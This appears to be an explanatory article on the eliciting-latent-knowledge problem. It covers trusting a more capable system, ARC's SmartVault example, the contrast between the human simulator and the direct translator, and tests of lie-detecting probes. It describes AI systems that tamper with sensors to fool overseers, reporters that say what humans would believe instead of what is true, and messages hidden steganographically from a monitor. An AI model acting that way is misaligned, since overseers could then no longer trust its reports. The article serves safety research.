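# Eliciting latent knowledge: a problem posed between agent foundations and machine-learning oversight research

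## Two research traditions on trusting a more capable system

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem in AI safety of how to train a neural network to report the information it has, including facts its overseers cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, posed it in December 2021. The problem arises when a system predicts or plans better than its overseers. For example, the system's internal state may reflect that a camera is showing a false picture, while the overseers, who have only the camera, approve.

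The question of how far anyone can rely on something more capable than themselves is much older than the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Two groups of researchers worked on it through the 2010s, mostly separately and with quite different ideas of what would count as an answer. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, and was based mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Empirical oversight research uses experiments to study how people, or weaker models, can supervise stronger neural networks, and developed largely inside AI companies.

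### Delegating to a successor

MIRI's researchers call their version of the worry robust delegation. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described it in *Robust Delegation* (2018), which became a section of a longer paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019). An initial agent decides exactly what a much more intelligent successor will look like. The problem is how to make sure that the successor keeps serving the initial agent's goals. A person building an AI system faces this problem, and so does an AI system writing an improved version of itself. Demski and Garrabrant also give royal succession as an example that doesn't involve AI.

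The initial agent may be unable to write down exactly what it wants. Nor can anyone check the successor's actions against a list drawn up beforehand, because delegation is pointless unless the successor has some freedom to learn things the initial agent does not know and to act on them. The successor might be malicious, but Demski and Garrabrant think there is a more basic problem: "we don't even know what it means not to be." They ask the reader to imagine helping a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler's wants may make no consistent sense to an adult, and an adult who chooses the questions carefully can make the toddler seem to want almost anything. A helper has to be more capable than the one it helps to be worth having, but this difference in ability also makes the one being helped a poor supervisor.

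An agent planning a drive to a new city chooses the route and leaves each turn of the wheel to its later self. MIRI calls this kind of trust Vingean reflection. The agent is confident that its future self will apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, without predicting exactly what it will do. Standard decision theory has trouble expressing this idea because it assumes an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows what that self will do.

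Agent foundations researchers wanted a theorem stating conditions under which an idealised reasoner can justifiably trust a successor, however capable the successor becomes. The standard example is the work on tiling agents that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published in 2013. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to remove it from its later selves, so that the property repeats through time as a tile repeats across a floor.

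Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study agents that act only on what they can prove. To trust a successor that uses the same proof system, such an agent would like to accept that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result of mathematical logic, shows that if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can already prove P. An agent that accepted the principle for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. Trusting without grounds also fails, because an agent that trusts its future self this way can put a task off forever, always leaving it to a later self.

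Progress since then has been narrow. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched tiling results for agents that reason in probabilities, which Löb's theorem does not obstruct in the same way. By their definition, one agent trusts another when it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. One of their proofs derives an agent's self-trust from the assumption that its own decisions are good, which they call "bold and unjustifiable", and they then look for more realistic assumptions. They list a human trusting an AI system among the intended applications, but say that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they yield practical advice on it.

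### Learning from human judgement

The machine-learning version concerns systems that people actually build, such as neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An input such as an image enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each of which turns the list it receives into a new one. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. They contain, in some form, whatever the network works out on the way to its output, but people can seldom read it directly from them.

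To train a network, engineers choose a loss: a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out the slope of the loss L with respect to every parameter and moves the parameters θ slightly downhill,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η sets the size of the step.

The loss depends only on the training examples, so two networks with the same loss can generalise quite differently to other inputs. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to tell types of bugs apart on microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate, but it was relying on the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed between bugs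 because the laboratory had made their slides on different days.

People often can't write down the desired output in advance, but they can recognise it when they see it, as with a good summary. So they label outputs as good or bad, or rank them, and engineers train the network to produce outputs that score well. In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built an early version, a learner that chose actions it predicted a person would rate highly in the short term. Developers now use the same idea in training commercial chatbots.

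The weakness is that the score records what the judge thinks of the output. This works well enough while the judge can tell good work from bad. Once the network can produce work whose faults the judge cannot see, training no longer discourages those faults, and it will encourage them if they make the work look better. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises for the measure. They add that a measure may hold up well under weak optimisation and then fail under strong optimisation with little or no warning. Good results on this year's model are therefore weak evidence about a much stronger one.

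Researchers have proposed several ways to stretch the judge's reach:

- **Amplification**, Paul Christiano's proposal, has many copies of a limited agent split a hard question into parts that each copy can handle.
- **Debate** sets two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a flaw is easier to see once an opponent has pointed to it.
- **Weak-to-strong supervision**, which came after 2021, trains a strong model on the labels of a weaker one and measures how much of the strong model's ability comes through, as a stand-in for people supervising systems beyond them.

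In machine-learning oversight research, success means a measurable improvement on an existing system. MIRI's blog post *New paper* (2016) fairly describes how the two traditions differ. Agent foundations starts with the least understood long-term problems, since those probably need the most work. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, starts with the long-term problems that apply best to present systems, since those are easiest to connect to existing research.

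### Informed oversight

Christiano took part in both traditions. He co-authored "Concrete Problems" and had discussed with MIRI's researchers some of the topics they later worked on. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and then moved to ARC (Filan, 2021).

In 2016 Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem. When a person rates the actions of a learning system, how can engineers train the system to take actions that are good and that the person can also assess accurately? It is not enough for the overseer to be cleverer than the system, as Taylor and colleagues explain with the example of a system that writes novels. The system may be a good deal less intelligent than its human judge and still copy an existing novel, rewording it just enough to defeat a text search. Copying this way is easy, but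 the judge has to find the original to detect it.

The other example is less plausible but leaves no doubt about the principle. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B must make sure that A is not passing messages to system C. The lowest-order bits of an ordinary picture are random noise. If A encrypts a message with C's public key and hides it in those bits, B has no effective way to tell the doctored picture from an ordinary one without C's private key, even if B is much more intelligent than A.

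To state the requirement more exactly, let A now be the system in training, y its action, U(y) the real value of that action, and B(y) the overseer's score. Training on B(y) is safe if the score is a good estimate of U(y) even given everything A knows. One way to meet this condition, described on the reference page *informed oversight*, is to let the overseer see A's thought processes as well as its action. But the overseer must then understand those processes, and the page's author wanted a method that assumes very little about how A thinks.

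Christiano suggested training the system to output a report r along with each action a. For the novelist, r might list the books the story draws on, and training would reward an informative report even when it lowers the story's score. This works for plagiarism because people have already thought of that offence, but Taylor and colleagues could not say what form r should take if it must also expose offences nobody has thought of.

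Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* offers a solution that assumes, among other things, that the overseers can specify a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment. This assumes away much of the problem, and Saunders lists describing such a set in the general case as future work.

"Concrete Problems" discusses a related problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a system when human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight would be difficult even if feedback were free, because the overseer is limited in what it can find out.

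### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

In July 2016 MIRI made informed oversight one of eight problems in a new research agenda. The examples above come from that agenda, which was written by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. MIRI said it would spend about half of its research time on the agenda from then on, because advanced AI might arrive fairly soon and descend directly from the machine learning of the time, a possibility its older work did not especially address. It renamed that older programme "agent foundations" at the same time.

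The eight problems include learning to notice when training data leave a question open, imitating a human reliably, and finding regularisers that discourage side effects. A regulariser is an extra penalty in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The problems concerned machine learning, but the standard of proof stayed close to MIRI's own. Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees like "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They also considered a method unsatisfactory in the long run if it relied on the system not discovering some fact or not thinking of some strategy.

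The problem in the agenda closest to ELK is called generalisable environmental goals. Suppose engineers want a system that puts lunch in a room, and they train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The system might find a way to make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. Nothing in the training data distinguishes this strategy from providing lunch. More sensors would help for a while, but Taylor and colleagues doubted that this would keep working against highly capable systems. They wanted the system to learn a goal about the room itself, so that fooling every sensor at once would earn no reward.

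Probability theory has terms for the distinction. The camera picture and the scale reading are observed variables. What is really on the table is a latent variable: it affects the observations, but nobody observes it directly. A Bayes net is a diagram of such dependencies, with a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another when the second depends on the first. Here an object S has arrows to a picture C and a weight W, and the probability of any full combination is a product with one factor per node:

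P(S, C, W) = P(S) · P(C | S) · P(W | S).

Inference means working backwards from what one has observed to the probable value of what one has not. Suppose that during training the table holds a real sandwich half the time and a replica one time in a thousand, and that both always produce the right picture and weight. When the sensors indicate a sandwich, the chance that it is real is 0.5 / 0.501, or 99.8 per cent. Later the system finds replicas cheaper to make, and the table holds a real sandwich 5 per cent of the time and a replica 45 per cent. The sensors read the same as before, but the chance that the sandwich is real has fallen to 0.05 / 0.5, or 10 per cent. A judge who learned to trust the sensors in training will keep pressing the button. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, later described their own problem as a possible route to goals of this kind.

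Little came of the agenda itself. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI graded its own progress in 2016 on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Most of the machine-learning agenda fell under two headings, error tolerance and value specification, which received a 1 and a 2. MIRI had forecast a 3 for each. Work on logical uncertainty, from the older programme, received a 5. Vingean reflection received a 4, against a forecast of 1. MIRI based each grade on the largest technical result under that heading, which favours areas where theorems are within reach.

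Taylor, who led the agenda, explained the failure in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. Taylor's one concrete line of work, on noticing ambiguous training data, looked in retrospect like a dead end. Taylor spent most of the period working on other things, so the low marks partly reflect how little effort the agenda received. But Taylor mainly blamed the difficulty of the problems and how the team had chosen them. The problems seemed important and plausibly solvable, but nobody had a strong intuition about how to solve them, whereas MIRI's researchers had had one for logical uncertainty.

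Researchers also had no agreed way to recognise a solution. Taylor wrote that for environmental goals it was not clear there was even "a recognizable mathematical statement for what the problem is". Taylor came to think that such problems were philosophically as well as mathematically hard, and that formalising the current ideas about them would fail because the ideas were confused.

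## The vault example and the exact problem

Christiano and colleagues began with a story instead of a formal statement of their problem. The story was concrete enough that readers could tell when a proposed method had failed. In it, an imaginary building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators (parts that move or switch things). The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to combine the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so they train an AI system to do it.

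### How the vault chooses its actions

The main part of the system is the predictor, a neural network that takes in the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take next. It predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. People can follow some of the action sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated for that.

People can still judge the results. They watch predicted videos and rate them, and engineers train another model to imitate the ratings. A search procedure then looks through possible action sequences for the one with the best rating. If v(a) is the video that the predictor forecasts for the action sequence a, and r is the rating, the vault carries out

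a* = argmax r(v(a)), taken over all the sequences a that it considers.

For simplicity, the vault chooses all its actions at once and the search can try every option. A real system would act, look and plan again, but Christiano and colleagues do not think this difference changes the problem.

The formula rates a plan only by the video, so a plan that protects the diamond and a plan that loses it but leaves a convincing picture get the same score. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The search procedure can choose a plan with this effect without any ill will, just by coming across one, and a more thorough search is more likely to do so. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, later wrote a miniature vault as a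 computer program, where a robber's code can remove the diamond and leave a rock that is just as hard.

The owners could add cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but, like Taylor's team, would not rely on it. The owners would also be buying more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. A guard who visits the vault in person is effectively another sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

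The alternative is to use information the predictor already has. Suppose a robber will disable the camera and take the diamond, and the predictor correctly predicts that the screen will still show a diamond. An intact camera would have shown an empty pedestal, so the predictor's computation must reflect the tampering somehow. If the owners could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

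This is the latent knowledge in the problem's name. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that it is latent for the person asking, and may or may not be latent for the machine. The person may lack the data or be unable to read it, like an operator looking at a drone's raw laser measurements.

### The reporter and its training

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages, first inferring what is going on and then turning the result into a predicted video. They attach a second output branch, or "head", to the end of the first stage. This head, called the reporter, answers questions in ordinary language and can draw on everything the predictor has inferred.

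Engineers cannot train the reporter directly on the questions that matter most, because a plan that fools the people watching the video also leads them to write wrong answers for training. The baseline strategy is therefore to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it still answers honestly on hard ones. During this training, a weak AI system operates the vault, so that people can tell what happened from the video and the actions. It may sometimes tamper with the sensors, but only in ways obvious to the people watching.

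Each training example has some opening footage b, a sequence of actions a, and later footage c. The predictor turns these into z, a list of numbers that encodes what it takes to be happening. A person poses a question q that they think has an unambiguous answer, the reporter R answers it from z, and the person gives the answer a penalty ℓ, which is zero if the answer is good. Training minimises the average penalty,

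L(R) = E[ ℓ(b, a, c, q, R(q, z)) ].

The reporter has access to z and the person does not. The person can only compare the answer with the footage and the actions.

Christiano had described this plan in an earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. His example is a system that makes money for its owner and also answers questions. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner wants to hear about the merger and the talks between executives that led the system to expect it. One reason for optimism is that the system has to understand the situation to do its job, so putting that understanding into words may be the easiest way for it to answer. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists among them expected some strategy to produce this kind of honest generalisation.

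### Two reporters with the same loss

Christiano and colleagues test the baseline on a simplified case in which the predictor forecasts by inference in a large Bayes net. It fixes the nodes for the opening footage and the actions, then computes the probabilities of the rest. The people who label the data also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one, with nodes for things like robbers and diamonds. Real predictors are surely messier, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why that would make it easier to train an honest reporter, and they expect that any real solution must also work in the simplified case.

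The desired reporter is the **direct translator**, which calculates the value of each node in the human's net from the nodes in the predictor's net. For example, the predictor's net may have a node for what is at each point in space, while the human's has one node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points where the predictor's net has the diamond and checks which of the human's options they fall under.

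The reporter they fear is the **human simulator**. It takes from the predictor only the actions and the footage, including forecast footage. It then fills in the human's net with what a human would conclude from them and gives that as its answer, whereas the direct translator fills in the net with what the human should believe.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in two worlds where the camera shows exactly the same thing.

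| Camera picture | What really happened | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on pedestal | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond on pedestal | Someone hacked the camera and stole the diamond | Yes | No |

The training data contain no cases like the stolen diamond, because the engineers included only situations that people judge correctly. In those situations, what a human would believe is also what is true. Provided that the predictor understands these easy cases as well, the two reporters give the same answer to every training question. Every term in the average is then equal, and

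L(direct translator) = L(human simulator).

Both reporters fit the training data equally well, so which one gradient descent finds depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to settle on some solutions rather than others with the same loss. Christiano and colleagues say that nobody knows which reporter training would find, and that this is reason enough not to trust the baseline. They do not claim that it would find the human simulator.

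Countless rules fit any finite set of training data, but most of them are not a concern. Christiano and colleagues set aside reporters that answer correctly except in 2022, when they say "banana", because ordinary ways of favouring simple solutions should rule these out. The human simulator is harder to rule out because it copies the process that produced the labels, in which people watched videos and drew conclusions. In an earlier post, Christiano adds that a system that already predicts people as part of its task could reuse that machinery, but might have to build a translation of its own concepts from scratch.

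The terms have lasted. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still explains the problem as a contrast between a direct translator and a human simulator.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two answers can differ. The vault's AI has chosen a complicated action sequence, the predicted video shows the diamond in its place, and the question is "Has anyone tampered with the camera?"

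The human can't follow the actions and gives tampering a prior probability of 1 per cent. The human also believes that an untampered camera shows the diamond 99 per cent of the time and that a tampered one always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of tampering after seeing the diamond is

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.01 / 0.9901 ≈ 1.01 per cent.

The predictor's internal calculation takes the action sequence into account, and these actions usually end in a disabled camera. It starts from 95 per cent. With the same assumptions about the camera, it gets

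(0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.95 / 0.9995 ≈ 95.05 per cent.

The human simulator answers "almost certainly not" and the direct translator answers "very probably", though both do the arithmetic correctly. The picture is very weak evidence because a diamond is almost equally likely to appear on the screen either way. Nearly all the information is in the actions, which the human cannot interpret.

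This way of modelling the human comes from *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a follow-up to Christiano's earlier post. Let s be a possible history of the world, O(s) what an observer would see in it, and ω what the observer actually saw. An idealised human answers the question q with

Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The human is assumed to update on the observations and then read the answer off the resulting probabilities. Real people make more mistakes than this, but even a human simulator that does the updating perfectly can give the wrong answer about the vault.

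In a case from the training data, the weak system tampers clumsily. The picture smears in a way that tampering produces half the time and an untouched camera produces once in ten thousand. The human's estimate rises from 1 per cent to 0.005 / 0.005099, or about 98 per cent. The predictor's estimate, if it again starts from 95 per cent, rises above 99.99 per cent. Both reporters answer yes, the human marks both answers as good, and both reporters have zero loss.

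### Mistakes in the labels

The tie depends on perfect labels. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 training questions and that clever tampering misled the people who labelled 20 of them (these numbers are also invented). The direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels, so its average loss is 0.002 if each mismatch counts as a loss of 1. The human simulator reproduces the labellers' mistakes and keeps a loss of zero, so the training loss now favors it over the direct translator.

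Astral Codex Ten explains that one wrong label can be enough to make "say what the questioner thinks is true" fit the data better than "tell the truth." The human simulator gains this advantage only from mistakes that follow a pattern a model of the person could predict.

Christiano and colleagues thought that careful engineering could reduce this problem. Training that rewards exact imitation of human answers penalises the direct translator even for arbitrary differences in wording. They suggest instead comparing each answer with an alternative and penalising it only when it is unambiguously worse. This is sometimes too forgiving. If the diamond does stay in the room, a forecast of 10 per cent may not be unambiguously worse than one of 90 per cent. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out ways a person might be wrong, so that the person declines to label doubtful cases, and rechecking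 the few examples that most influence the reporter.

The more examples training needs, the lower the error rate in the data must be. With 10,000 examples, a rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough. With a billion examples, the rate would have to be about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think this is possible with enough care.

Others have seen bad labels as the main obstacle, and Yudkowsky expected them to cause trouble for sufficiently powerful systems. Christiano and colleagues put the issue aside because perfect labels would still leave the tie. A training method that favored the direct translator given perfect labels would also tolerate a few errors. Working on the tie first seems right, although it leaves open how many errors such a method could tolerate.

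Friedl and colleagues have since proved versions of both points. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be human. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, unless the training method can choose between equally capable agents.

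### The problem statement

The formal problem starts from the unaligned benchmark, Christiano and colleagues' name for the system engineers would build if they ignored the problem. It consists of an architecture M with parameters θ, a loss function, and an optimisation algorithm that finds parameters θ* with a low loss. In the vault example, the benchmark is the predictor, but it could also be a network that labels images or an agent that learns by acting in the world.

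Anyone who proposes a solution has to supply a modified architecture M⁺. It has the same inputs and outputs as M, but after producing its other outputs it can also answer a question Q in natural language. They must also supply a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation to the original. The trained system then has to meet three conditions:

1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
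2. When nobody asks it a question, it has about the same loss as the benchmark.
3. When someone asks it a question Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′.

The limits on time, computation and loss exist because of competition. If an honest vault took far more resources to train or guarded diamonds far less well, somebody would be tempted to build a dishonest one. Ideally, the extra resources needed for honesty would grow more slowly than those needed for the benchmark.

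If a robber's trick also deceives the predictor, a reporter that says the diamond is safe has not failed, because the condition on answers does not require them to be true. Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction in their formal version, where an answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what is most probable under the agent's own model of the world.

### What counts as knowing

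Everything now depends on the word "know". Philosophers can reasonably ask whether a neural network knows anything, and Christiano and colleagues do not offer a formal definition. They do not expect to have one until someone solves the problem. Instead they list informal signs that a model, on a particular input, gave the answer A to a question while knowing that A′ was better:

- The question is plainly about something in the real world, which they call Z. Its meaning is clear in this case and in all the relevant training examples.
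- A and A′ are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty.
- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about Z, even in hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly where people can work out Z themselves, if this lowered its loss.
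- Z matters to the model's original task, so that the best output would be very different if Z were different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and this is part of why the model has a low loss.
- On this particular input, the model's output has a much lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would have if A were the better answer. This is because of the same feature.

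In the disabled camera example, Z is whether the camera is working, and "yes" and "no" mean very different things. People know roughly what a working camera would show after a theft, and a system that predicts human conversation well enough has learned how people talk about cameras. The predictor forecast that the screen would still show the diamond after the robber had taken it, and this was correct only because the camera was disabled. A working camera would have shown an empty pedestal. A reporter that says the camera is working therefore contradicts the fact that made the forecast correct.

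Christiano and colleagues say that none of these signs is necessary for knowledge, and that they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary system. Even when all of the signs are present, people might doubt that the model really knew. Until there is a definition, the researchers rely on human judgement, which they admit is unsatisfactory. They defend this on the grounds that every approach so far fails in cases where nobody would doubt that the model knew. They would count it as progress if the remaining disputes were over whether a model really knew.

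Researchers can use the criteria to show convincingly that a method fails, but not to prove that a method works. So the criteria do not supply the recognisable mathematical statement that Taylor had found missing.

### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues also limit which questions the reporter must answer. In narrow elicitation, people ask only questions that already mean something to them and have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what is happening. The reporter does not have to settle borderline cases or teach people new concepts. If something happens for reasons outside human understanding, the reporter may say that it happened by chance.

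Suppose an AI system represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The system's model may contain no single object that lasts the whole minute. It should still say yes, because "the same chair" is the human's explanation for why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05, and the explanation is sound. If someone had secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, since it looks the same because someone chose a good match. That explanation would also be wrong if someone had replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, even though people might disagree about whether the result is the same chair.

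In the other case, the AI system attributes flu to viruses, and its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. Narrow elicitation does not require the system to explain viruses to them. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for people falling ill together, the system should say that there was miasma. Something real caused the pattern, and "miasma" is their word for it. If a poisoner got hold of the guest list and poisoned all ten, the system should not report miasma, although the overseers might see the same pattern. Christiano and colleagues would not accept a case like this as proof that a method had failed, because the theory of miasma is too vague to give an unambiguous right answer.

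In both cases, the reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what people see from others that would look the same. When a camera shows a healthy person, it may be working normally, or it may be pointing at a recording, an automaton or an actor. The reporter does not need to describe the trick, but it must not say the ordinary explanation is true when it isn't.

The limits are clearest in an example about Alice and Bob. Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven. If tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards seven, "it was random" is still an acceptable explanation, since people have no better one for such choices. Then Alice asks for the capital of France and he says Paris. If someone had hollowed out part of his brain and a machine there supplied the word, it would be plainly wrong to say he learned it at school.

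Christiano and colleagues think that narrow questions may be enough for safety. If an AI system keeps people safe and gives them time, people can work out the harder questions about what they want for themselves. In a future that is going well, it should be obvious whether people are alive and healthy, so if that is unclear, something has already gone wrong.

Narrow elicitation would miss slow manipulation, however. Someone might choose a ten-second advertisement so skilfully that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips, without ever having noticed anything wrong. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with this separately, by comparing what the viewer would have come to want after seeing other advertisements they could have watched.

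## Trust restated as a question about knowledge

Answers to narrow questions matter to the vault's owners only if they help them decide whether to trust a plan. The case that Christiano and colleagues make for this comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable model makes its predictions partly from facts that its overseers lack.
2. The overseers can reach those facts by asking narrow questions.
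3. Honest answers to such questions are enough for them to reject dangerous plans.
4. The overseers can therefore rely on a system stronger than themselves without following its reasoning.

This is another approach to robust delegation. MIRI wanted a guarantee about a successor's goals, but the vault's owners want one about a system's answers. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage because a question about a camera has an objective answer that does not depend on what an AI system is "trying" to do.

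Christiano and colleagues also doubt that people could manage without such a guarantee. To them, researchers who expect things to go well in practice seem to hold one of two views. Some expect the baseline strategy to work, while others plan to use only weaker systems, whose work people can still check piece by piece, until those systems help find something better. Christiano and colleagues had met nobody who was content never to solve the problem, and so never to know, for example, whether a factory that AI systems were building in Tanzania was making tiny drones to kill everyone.

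*ELK shaving*, a 2022 forum post, argues that the plan is circular because trusting the system's answer seems no different from trusting the system. The objection is fair if a single agent both chooses the plan and answers the question, since an agent with a reason to hide a theft also has a reason to lie about it. In the vault example, though, a search procedure picks the plans, and the reporter is a separate component with no stake in them. The owners have to trust the training that produced the reporter. They can test that training on questions whose answers they know, but the human simulator would pass the same test.

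### Whether there is a belief to report

If the predictor correctly forecasts the result of tampering, its calculations must reflect that tampering. But a calculation can depend on a fact without containing a belief about it, and some researchers deny that neural networks have beliefs at all. The dispute mostly concerns large language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called such a network a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without any model of the world. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model has knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

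Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because they help her make money. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a network predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that language models have beliefs. Whether training pushes a network towards beliefs, and about what, is largely an empirical question, since philosophers have modelled environments in which a creature gains nothing by learning about its surroundings. In the vault, training pushes strongly towards beliefs about any fact that affects the camera picture, but may not push towards beliefs about other facts.

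### Finding the right representation

Even if the predictor has beliefs, its activations also represent much else. To forecast a burglary, it may have to represent what the thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and what a very clever observer with the same cameras would conclude. If that observer is right about every training example, a reporter could learn to give the observer's conclusions instead of the predictor's beliefs. Such a reporter would resemble the human simulator but be more capable and harder to catch.

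The predictor's view might also be spread over several parts that sometimes disagree. A reporter could then do well in training by reading only one part that usually agrees with the majority. Other beliefs may not be stored explicitly anywhere, so the reporter has to infer them. Such inference is legitimate up to a point, but it can also produce plausible answers that don't reflect what the predictor believes.

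Levinstein and Herrmann ran into a simple version of this difficulty when they tested probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had built probes that used a language model's activations to judge whether a statement was true, and the probes did well on subjects outside their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. Their probes classified statements of scientific fact correctly 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer.

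They then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. They trained new probes, adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Better data would eliminate some of these but not all, because people can only label statements whose truth they can agree on.

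Requiring logical consistency does not settle the matter either. The probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 1. But if x is a statement and B(x) means that most people believe it, then

Pr(x and B(x)) + Pr(not x, or not B(x)) = 1

holds too. A probe for "true and widely believed" therefore passes this test as easily as a probe for "true".

Even an accurate probe may not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, so the predictions depend entirely on what the uncle says but contradict what he believes. A probe could likewise extract a correct answer from activations that lead the network to the opposite answer.

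*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate, coherent and work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to output. A state can meet each condition to varying degrees. Christiano and colleagues' signs of knowledge already include something like the condition on use, since the feature that tracks a fact must help explain the model's low loss. Training a reporter on its answers does not check whether this condition is met.

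Economists have a neat way to get honest probabilities from people. Someone announces a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If they really give the claim a probability of p, they expect to receive

p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²).

The expected payoff is greatest when x = p, so an honest report earns the most. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Training rewards could perhaps replace the money, but someone would still have to check whether the claim was true before giving the reward, and the vault's owners need answers about exactly the claims they can't check.

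Tests in 2026 have not removed these doubts. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses they collected from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the model played the same character throughout.

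In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models with hidden beliefs, which they confirmed by reading the models' written reasoning, and on models simply prompted to lie. Detectors based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on the models with hidden beliefs. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 82 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because the researchers had chosen beliefs that were visible there. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

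These failures of particular methods do not show that the facts cannot be recovered. Christiano and colleagues had expected the difficulty. They wrote that if a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could look at it, though they would have to make sure that it did not track whether a human thinks the diamond is there. The hard cases arise when a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations. A reporter can then more or less invent the structure that its evaluators hope to find.

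### When an honest answer is not enough

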